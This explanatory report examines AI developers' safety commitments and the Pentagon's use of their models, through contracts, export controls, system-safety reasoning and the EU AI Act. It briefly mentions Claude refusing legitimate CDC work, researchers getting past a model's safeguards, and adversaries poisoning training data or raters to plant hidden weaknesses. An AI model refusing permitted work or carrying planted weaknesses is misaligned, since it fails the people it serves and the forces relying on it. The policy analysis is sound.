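# AI Developers' Safety Commitments and the Military Use of Their Models

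## The developers, their safety commitments and their military customers

Of the few companies that build the most capable artificial-intelligence models and sell access to them, four American ones matter most for this subject: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. Developers like these make safety commitments, which are public or contractual statements of what they will do, or refuse to do, to keep their AI from causing harm. All four have also signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War.

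In early 2026 Anthropic's safety commitments conflicted with what the Pentagon wanted from it. The dispute was over contract terms, but it raised broader questions about how far an AI system's safety depends on what people use it for, whether anyone can steer a capable system toward beneficial uses, and how well developers keep their promises under pressure from customers and governments.

### One model, many customers

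These companies sell general-purpose models, usually large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce text or computer code on request. With access to tools such as a web browser, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

Training such a model is very expensive, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so a developer has good reason to sell widely. The same skills are also useful to many kinds of customers. A teacher who wants a chapter summarized, a bank with a contract to check and a staff officer with four hundred pages of supply records to read all need much the same thing. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, describes customers ranging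 from Fortune 500 firms and federal agencies to small businesses and individual consumers. Much military work is office work too. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the armed services were already using generative AI for tasks such as tech support and finding files.

Unlike a company that makes missile guidance systems, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know in advance what its product will be used for. It learns this from its customers, if at all, so it has to state its limits on use separately from the product.

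### Five forms of safety commitment

The most familiar form is the usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may use its models for, which it can change on its own. The developer also enforces the policy and can cut a customer off, but only if it can see what the customer is doing. Anthropic often can with the commercial version of Claude, because automated safeguards look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. But it has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model and no technical means of enforcing its policy for military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes, among the facts both sides accepted, that this policy is "a purely contractual limit".

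A contract clause is a limit that both sides have agreed to, and neither can change it alone. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs together in March 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the original wording on surveillance covered only "private information", and the new wording also names personal data that the government buys commercially. In principle a developer can go to court over a breach or stop supplying the model, but military secrecy makes it difficult to find out that a breach has happened. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) treated as unsolved the problem of making sure that the Pentagon keeps to agreed terms, or even to the law.

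Technical safeguards are protections built into the model or the service around it. They include refusals trained into the model, classifiers that detect misuse, and monitoring. They work without anyone having to invoke them, which is an advantage but sometimes obstructs legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make legitimate work possible.

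Developers decide which safeguards to build, but a large customer can get a different set. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced versions of Claude for agencies that handle secrets, which "refuse less" when given classified information. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot affect what the model does. Anthropic also has no back door into a model once it is running in a national security system, so it can rely only on the protections in the model at delivery.

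A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan to apply safeguards, or pause, when its models reach specified dangerous capabilities. It depends much more on what a model can do than on who is buying it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each level. The developer writes the framework, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and can revise the text. Outsiders can hold the developer to its plan only where a law gives them a way to do so.

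Finally, a developer can publish a written statement of its model's values, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. The statement's effect depends on how well training instills those values. The developer can change it at any time, and neither customers nor the public can enforce it. It also may not describe the model that the military uses. Reason cites reporting that Claude's government versions have looser guardrails, and notes that nobody has published their modified constitutions. The same article quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher at the Cato Institute, who considers xAI the bigger problem because it has released so little about its models' values.

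### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated March 16, 2026, explains how the company adapts its rules for public bodies. Anthropic may sign contracts that fit the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. It weighs five things:

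- whether its models suit the proposed use
- what legal authority the agency has
- how willing the agency is to keep talking with Anthropic
- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under

These are all judgment calls that Anthropic makes, so an outsider could not tell from the list whether a given agency qualifies.

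The page gives one example of a permitted exception, foreign intelligence analysis for carefully selected agencies. When Anthropic first announced the exceptions, along with the sale of its Claude 3 models to US intelligence agencies, it said this meant combating human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The 2026 page keeps every other restriction in force, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

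Less than three weeks before the date on that page, Anthropic's chief executive had described much broader use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Claude was used extensively across the Pentagon and other security agencies for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. According to the undisputed facts in the court case, as of January 2026 the usage policy that applied to the Pentagon's work allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and certain kinds of intelligence collection.

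Intelligence analysis is consistent with the help page. Offensive cyber operations are hard to reconcile with the page's ban on malicious ones, unless "malicious" excludes whatever a government lawfully orders. That reading is possible, but it isn't stated on the page, and most readers would assume the ban covers breaking into someone else's network.

The ban on the "design or use of weapons" also seems hard to reconcile with helping to plan military operations, since such planning is difficult to separate from the use of weapons. Amodei names only fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance as uses that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts have always excluded. The Pentagon's version of the surveillance ban is narrower than the public page's, covering only mass surveillance of Americans rather than all domestic surveillance. As for the Level 2 limit, Anthropic's announcement of Claude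 Gov gives no safety level for those models, so a reader cannot tell whether the exceptions page applies to them.

The contracts probably changed without Anthropic updating the public page, because the page's sentences about the remaining bans and about Level 2 match the Claude 3 announcement almost word for word. A more generous reading is that foreign intelligence is only an example of a wider power to tailor contracts, but then it is unclear what "all other use restrictions" remaining could mean. On either reading, someone who relied on the public page would have misunderstood what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude. There is stronger evidence for the two exclusions that Amodei names, since the court found it undisputed that the Pentagon's version of the policy had always contained them.

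### The July 2025 agreements

Anthropic's main direct agreement with the Pentagon dates from July 14, 2025, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning multi-step tasks that AI agents carry out, across a range of missions. The office described the awards as part of a "commercial-first" approach, in which the military adopts what industry already makes.

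Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a flexible but binding instrument that pays for research and prototypes without all the rules of a traditional defense contract. The $200 million is a ceiling and a poor guide to what the Pentagon has spent. HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590014* lists Anthropic's agreement as worth up to $1,999,998, perhaps the sum committed at the start.

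Anthropic announced that it would build prototypes and fine-tune them (train them further) on Pentagon data, help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange technical insights and operational feedback with the department. More detail came out in September 2026, after the news outlet The Intercept had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

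All four agreements contain an information-sharing provision that makes the relationship closer than an ordinary software sale. The companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, give feedback and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical crisis. In return, they may receive datasets for testing their models, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI.

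The developers also forecast risks. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reproduces a passage from the article that quotes the contracts' reasoning that frontier developers can see the next wave of models coming and so can help the department avoid "strategic surprise". That is plausible, since a developer's staff know its unreleased models better than outsiders do. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and would rather the public relied on independent assessment. A developer can be the best-informed forecaster and still have reasons to play down what it sees, so the Pentagon could ask for its forecast and also commission an independent one.

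In 2025 the Pentagon did not specify which missions the awards would support, and redactions in the released papers still hide many of the tasks. DefenseScoop, a trade publication, asked whether and how the department had vetted the four companies' models before the awards and did not get a full answer. OpenAI's deliverables include testing and refining "Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", a phrase the released text does not define.

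The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a released contract document that describes these Mission Models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected this wording when the Pentagon proposed it, and that the signed agreement leaves it out. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that this one was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said that the document was not final. The Pentagon then said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

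According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. The later agreement of February 27, 2026 has a section under the same heading, but the government has blacked out all of its text, so it is unknown whether the Pentagon got something similar in different wording.

### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

That February agreement extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, the closed computer systems the military uses for secret information. Anthropic's models were on those networks first, partly through the data company Palantir. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network until early 2026. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced deals to put other companies' technology on those networks. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech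 companies to use their AI* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX.

Little is public about the terms. A person familiar with one of the agreements told AP that it requires human oversight when the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously in a mission. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who counts Oracle as an eighth company, complained to the Secretary of Defense that the department had told Congress only that the agreements permit all "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) asked for the full text of each contract and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon did not offer Anthropic. Her complaint also bears on Anthropic's fifth criterion for exceptions, because legislators would struggle to oversee contracts they have not read.

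The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, a web portal where its staff can use commercial AI models for everyday work involving sensitive but unclassified information. It opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. DW reported that more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months. ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too.

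The dispute that kept Claude off the portal began in the fall of 2025, during talks about adding it. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits from the developer. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two red lines, uses that it says it will not permit for any customer. One is fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The other is mass domestic surveillance, a government's large-scale collection or analysis of data about people within its own jurisdiction. Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied that the department had other vendors,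 who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier from specified government contracts on security grounds. A federal judge ruled against both measures in August, but by then the Pentagon had signed up Anthropic's competitors for its classified networks.

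## What "dual use" means for a general-purpose model

"Dual-use" is the usual term for a technology like Claude, which can serve a school or a military headquarters. The term has two senses, and people debating military AI often switch between them.

In export control, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. In biology and computer security, the term more often means that a technology has both benign and harmful uses. A military use can be benign, as when an army plans the evacuation of a flooded town with a language model. Civilians can also do harm with the same model, as when a fraudster has it write thousands of letters in a bank's name. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes AI-facilitated cybercrime a priority for federal prosecutors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*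 (2026).

A ban on military use would therefore prohibit the evacuation planning but not the fraud. A ban on harmful use would allow the planning and prohibit the fraud, but someone has to decide what counts as harm, and the two sides in a war often disagree about that.

### Items, experiments and capabilities

Export-control law applies the label "dual use" to items. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". Taken literally, that covers trucks, rope and every chatbot. The law is workable only because exporters need permission in far fewer cases, mainly for items on a long technical list. They also need it for an unlisted item if the authorities tell them the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military purposes in a country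 under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must report it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), under which some forty states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, has a narrower test for its list. A listed item should be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The states also consider whether buyers could get the item elsewhere, and whether the states themselves can control its export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively.

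Life-science policy uses "dual use" in the benign-or-harmful sense and applies it to individual experiments. In the United States, "dual use research of concern" means research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily can qualify even if the researchers are all civilians trying to design a vaccine. Reviewers can examine such a proposal before the work begins, but a general-purpose model's uses are harder to review in advance because it will answer millions of unforeseen questions.

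*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in 2023, based the label on a model's capabilities. Under the order's definition, reproduced by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, a "dual-use foundation model" was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could be used in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities counted even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request.

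Despite its name, this definition depended little on whether a model's use was civilian or military. It would have covered a model that helped a lone criminal hack into hospitals, but might not have covered one that excelled at planning army supply routes. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but Executive Order 14409 also classifies models by capability. It calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer the model for government review before release.

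### Why control lists fit general models badly

A list works well for a laser because officials can specify a wavelength and a power above which an exporter needs a license. General-purpose models have no obvious equivalent. The 2023 order used computing power as a stand-in, requiring reports on models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequences. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers can match a large model's abilities with far less of it.

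The other Wassenaar criteria raise difficulties too. Summarizing supply records helps an army much as it helps a grocer, and it would be a stretch to call it a key element of military capability. The Arrangement's "sensitive" list excludes general commercially applied materials and components. China, whose companies also build advanced models, is not among the participating states named on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. A foreign customer can also use a model without receiving anything like a shipment, since the model can stay on a server in Virginia and send back answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three US advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

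In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the U.S. Commerce Department's export control agency, added an entry to its control list for the weights (the learned parameters) of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, formally removes the entry and focuses on chips and data centers.

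### Three test cases

Consider an image classifier that an ecologist trains to count elephants from the air. With different training pictures it could count military trucks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) put a close relative of this tool under control, requiring a license to export it anywhere except Canada. The entry covered software specially designed to train neural networks on overhead imagery, and only if it had all four of these features:

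- a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house
- a step that evened out the examples' scale, color and rotation
- training of the network to detect that object
- identification of the object in imagery by matching rotational patterns

None of the four features depends on what the object is. An ecologist's software with all four would have needed a license. But a general-purpose model that could recognize a tank on request would not, because it was not specially designed for that task. The entry was temporary and has presumably lapsed. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed its expiry date as January 6, 2023.

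These rules are harder to apply to a summarizer. A shop can use it on customers' mail, and an intelligence service can use the same program on intercepted messages. The EU's special category for cyber-surveillance items covers only those "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people, and EU law treats purely commercial applications such as billing and marketing as generally low-risk. The extra rule on exports that may assist internal repression applies only within that category, so a general summarizer seems to fall outside it even when the buyer is a secret police force. The arms-embargo rule could apply if someone built the summarizer into listed military equipment. Good summarizing probably would not have counted as a dangerous task under the 2023 US order either.

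In both of these cases, civilian and military uses differ in the data that the customer supplies. With a model that finds software flaws, the output itself can be dangerous. The same description of a flaw could help a hospital's engineers fix their system or help an extortionist break into it. Either could be working for a government, so the benign-or-harmful sense of dual use is much more informative here than the civilian-military one. Lists based on design would miss this model if its skill came from general training in code, but both executive orders single out this ability.

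### Four places to attach a restriction

Governments and developers can restrict what a model is able to do, who gets it, what they do with it, or where it runs.

| Restriction on | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Dangerous skills, whoever the user is | Harm that takes only ordinary skills, such as summarizing |
| Customer | Buyers whom the seller or government distrusts | Misuse by a trusted customer or through a borrowed account |
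| Use | The harmful act itself, whoever commits it | Acts that nobody checks or that the user disguises |
| Place of deployment | Use in distrusted countries or on unsuitable equipment | Harmful use inside an approved place |

Limiting a model's capabilities also hurts benign users, because a model that cannot find software flaws cannot help a hospital fix its own. Developers can instead limit who uses the model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a powerful flaw-finding model to secure their own software. This works less well when the developer cannot tell benign customers from malicious ones.

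On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The models could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them, and a US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way past their safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the department relaxed the controls at the end of the month and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

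Mayer Brown considers the order legally novel in several ways. It was the first to treat a model as a controlled item, and it treated remote access as an export while Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power. One of its legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the license requirement covered foreigners from every country. The worry about the models' offensive abilities had a factual basis, but the restriction was far broader than the threat the department named.

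US export rules on AI now focus mainly on place. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. It therefore restricts by customer as well as place. It also distinguishes by use, because it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data center can need new authorization if its customers change. Someone therefore has to keep monitoring the customers after the sale, much as with a restriction on use. A developer can also restrict place, for example by running a model only in data centers and never on a drone. That would rule out some weapons, but staff at a headquarters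 could still ask the model to help choose targets.

Restrictions on use come closest to targeting what people object to. They would permit the evacuation plan and forbid the fraud. But applying them requires the most information, which developers often lack for military work.

Under OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026, a use must stay within the company's limits, such as those on surveillance and the use of force. The document rejects the simpler rule of allowing defense and forbidding offense, because an operation or capability may count as either one "depending on its purpose, context, and intended effects".

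The reasoning is sound for software flaws. A military may search for holes in its own network, look for the same holes in an enemy's, or break into an enemy's server to stop an attack already under way, which is an offensive tactic with a defensive aim. But purpose, context and intended effects are also what a supplier to a classified network is least able to see. OpenAI therefore proposes several layers of protection, including contract terms, specifications of how the model should behave and oversight of the customer. If a developer relies on purpose but cannot check it independently, the customer's own description of an operation will largely determine whether the use is judged acceptable.

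### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

All four kinds of restriction start from a finished model. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that much of the danger arises earlier, from the data and labor used to build the model. They criticize policymakers for focusing on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons while armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. In their view, commercial models spread these military capabilities simply by being on sale.

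They argue that the personal data advertisers use to find customers can also help an army find people. Developers train commercial models on large amounts of information about civilians, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. Developers have no reliable way to keep this information from contributing to surveillance and targeting, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone's data can expose that data to reconstruction. Attackers can also extract training data by querying a model, without obtaining its weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not solve the problem, and neither does banning the sale of the data if a model trained on it remains on sale.

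This is a persuasive warning about privacy, but it is less clear that the model's military usefulness comes from the personal data inside it. One of the paper's examples is a contractor's product that takes in open-source intelligence and writes targeting reports. Another is a set of smart glasses that used face recognition to find web pages about strangers and then had a language model infer their names and jobs. In both cases, the model received the revealing information at the time of use. If a developer removed all data about private individuals from the training data, the model would still be good at sorting a file of intercepted messages. The Israeli targeting systems that the paper cites, including Lavender, did rely on personal data, but the paper acknowledges that they are not foundation models.

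Events since 2024 also weaken the paper's view that attention to dangerous capabilities is misplaced. The June 2026 order concerned the ability to find software flaws. That ability could matter a great deal to an army, and it does not depend on personal data.

The paper's argument about supply chains seems stronger. Military engineering depends on traceability, meaning a record of where every part of a system came from. Nobody can provide that record for a model trained on much of the public web and on many people's ratings of its answers. An adversary could plant poisoned documents online or influence the raters, creating a hidden weakness in a model that an armed force later adopts. Commercial models may thus give adversaries military skills while also making the forces that buy them vulnerable. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that governments may have to keep military AI and personal data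 separate from commercial models, and should assess whether armed forces can build their own models without relying on commercial ones. They add that such models would still make mistakes and could leak data to someone who studied their outputs.

The natural reply is that controlling commercial models at the source would sacrifice most of their civilian benefit. A developer cannot remove a model's ability to summarize intercepts without also removing its ability to summarize mail, because they are the same ability. The paper supports part of this reply, since it says that AI has no distinctive hardware or software that governments could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing. The June shutdown was a small example of this loss. A control aimed at foreign misuse took two general products away from every customer, and one customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada,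 sued.

This reply defeats any proposal to remove general skills from commercial models, but Khlaaf and colleagues are not quite proposing that. A model trained without private individuals' data could still read contracts and write code, though it would probably know less about people who are not famous. Separate military models would leave civilian products unchanged, but the armed forces would have to pay for them and give up the cheap, fast-improving models that the Pentagon's commercial-first approach aims to exploit. A more trustworthy supply chain might justify that. Separate models would do little about foreign armies, though, which could keep using the civilian versions.

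## Whether an AI system's safety depends on what it is for

The proposal to build separate military models draws on an older idea in safety engineering, that nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing what it will do and where. For AI, the argument runs as follows:

- Harm comes from a system at work in a setting, which includes people, machinery and procedures as well as software.
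- The system's purpose fixes that setting, who uses the system and what a mistake costs.
- Therefore a model has no single level of safety apart from its purpose.

Purpose here means intended purpose, the use for which a developer designs, tests and supplies a system. If safety depends on purpose, a developer cannot use one set of test results to show that a general-purpose model is safe to sell to both a school and an army.

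### Safety as a property of whole systems

Aerospace engineers created the discipline of system safety in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Leveson, an MIT professor and a leading researcher in the field, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering*, 2014).

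Her best-known case is a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, causing serious injuries and deaths. Much of its software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20. Leveson (2017) explains in *The Therac-25* that the older machine had the same flaws, but its hardware design kept them from hurting anyone. An engineer could not have told from the code alone which machine was lethal.

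Leveson also rejects the belief that reused or off-the-shelf software is safer because so many people have already used it. This applies directly to the Pentagon's commercial-first approach. If millions of office workers are satisfied with a model, it can probably summarize a report, but their experience is weak evidence that it can help choose targets. Meeting its specification does not make software safe either. In nearly all the software accidents Leveson knows of, the program did what its designers had asked, but the requirements were flawed.

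The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to language models in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay mainly about deliberate misuse. They point out that the text of a phishing email is ordinary and might mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses elsewhere, for instance in email scanners. They also think it is easier to catch misuse afterwards, from an account's history of hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives.

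In military work, too, a model can't always tell from a request what its answer will be used for. A rescue team and a strike team might both ask, in the same words, for a summary of where a man has spent each evening this month. Reviewing the account's history would help, but in Claude's case only the Pentagon could do that.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of the essay's limits. They consider their argument weaker for accidents than for misuse, and they accept that some output, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used. But they also relied on an estimate that openly released models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. That estimate is hard to defend since the US government's June 2026 order over that ability, and developers now have more reason to restrict a model before they know who will use it.

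### Describing the conditions of use

If a system's safety depends on its setting, someone has to specify that setting. For this, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows the concept of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is shown to work. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

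Khlaaf's description of an AI system would cover its application, the people involved, how data enters and results leave, the effects on protected groups, and the organization's own assets. The people involved include those the system makes judgments about and those who are supposed to check it. Assessors then search the description for hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, and rate each by its probability and severity. A model with several intended uses needs an assessment for each one. Unless the assessment is limited to specific uses, Khlaaf argues, evaluating a general-purpose model is intractable because it has too many possible applications.

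The released parts of the July 2025 Pentagon agreements give a tester far too little detail about how the models will be used. A tester cannot tell from the term "warfighting" which languages the model will read, who will check its answers or what will happen when it is wrong. The redacted parts may be more specific.

Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior match human values. On this view, alignment is a requirement for what the system should do, while safety also covers harm the system does when it works as intended. This distinction is hard to apply to weapons, because a targeting system that works as intended gets people killed. Engineers can assess its safety only after someone has decided which deaths count as failures. The law of armed conflict partly decides this, since it protects civilians and soldiers who have surrendered.

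### One screening model, two purposes

Suppose a model screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are relevant, and is right 99% of the time on both relevant and irrelevant ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Irrelevant messages (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The model flags 10,098 messages, and only 99 of them, about 1%, are relevant. Irrelevant messages are so much more common that a 1% error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If *r* is the share of messages that are relevant, *s* the model's accuracy on relevant messages and *t* its accuracy on irrelevant ones, the share of flags that are correct is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*)).

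The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common relevant messages are where the model is used. If one message in ten were relevant, about 92% of the same model's flags would be correct. If only 100 in a million were relevant, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 irrelevant messages for half its flags to be correct.

Now suppose a company uses the model to find complaints about a rare product fault. A wrongly flagged message goes to the wrong desk. A clerk who spends thirty seconds on each flagged message can check them all in about 84 hours, whereas reading all million messages would take more than 8,000 hours. One complaint goes unanswered, but most companies would be very happy with this system.

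If a security service instead detains the sender of every flagged message, it could wrongly lock up 9,999 people to catch 99. If it targets them in a strike, it cannot correct its mistakes. The one missed message may also matter far more than a lost complaint, since it could be about a bomb. A service might therefore reasonably accept thousands of false flags if a flag leads only to a closer look.

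Suppose an analyst reads every flagged message and is also right 99% of the time. About 98 relevant messages and 100 irrelevant ones get through, so about half of the people on the final list should not be there. That share would be higher if the analyst and the model tended to make the same mistakes, and a joke about explosives might easily fool both. The term "intelligence analysis" covers both an intelligence service that reads the flagged messages first and one that acts on them immediately, so a useful statement of purpose has to include what happens after a message is flagged.

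*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites press reports that the Israeli military used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza when identifying targets, despite evidence that such models performed poorly in Arabic. It also cites an algorithm that used cell-tower data to estimate how many civilians a strike might affect, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A screening model that is 99% accurate on clean text will do worse on garbled transcripts. Newer models may well be better at Arabic, but an army would have to test them on its own intercepts to find out.

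Amodei's claim that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons also concerns only one purpose, and it could be true even if Claude is very good at office work.

### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, writes much of this reasoning into law. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Article 3 of the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company can therefore influence its legal duties by how it describes its product.

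The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Without this term, a provider could ignore an obvious danger by leaving it out of its description of the system.

Customers can also acquire duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. In its hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with the Copilot assistant, but someone at a customer company does so anyway. The company might then have taken on a provider's duties without realizing it. Those duties apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's main high-risk list, according to Modulos' *AI governance for defense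 across military, dual-use and civilian AI*.

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, treat the provider's intention in two different ways. A system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. But a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images also covers systems that nobody intended for this, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

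General-purpose models fit poorly into a law based on purpose, and European legislators did not rely on purpose alone. The Act treats these models separately, defining them by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. For the most powerful ones, it also uses "systemic risk", a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

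The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows that this exclusion covers private contractors as well as public bodies. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the official justification, which is about legal authority. It cites the treaty article under which national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and it describes public international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. The exclusion does not rest on a finding that military systems are safer, and it covers some of the uses in which mistakes can do the most harm.

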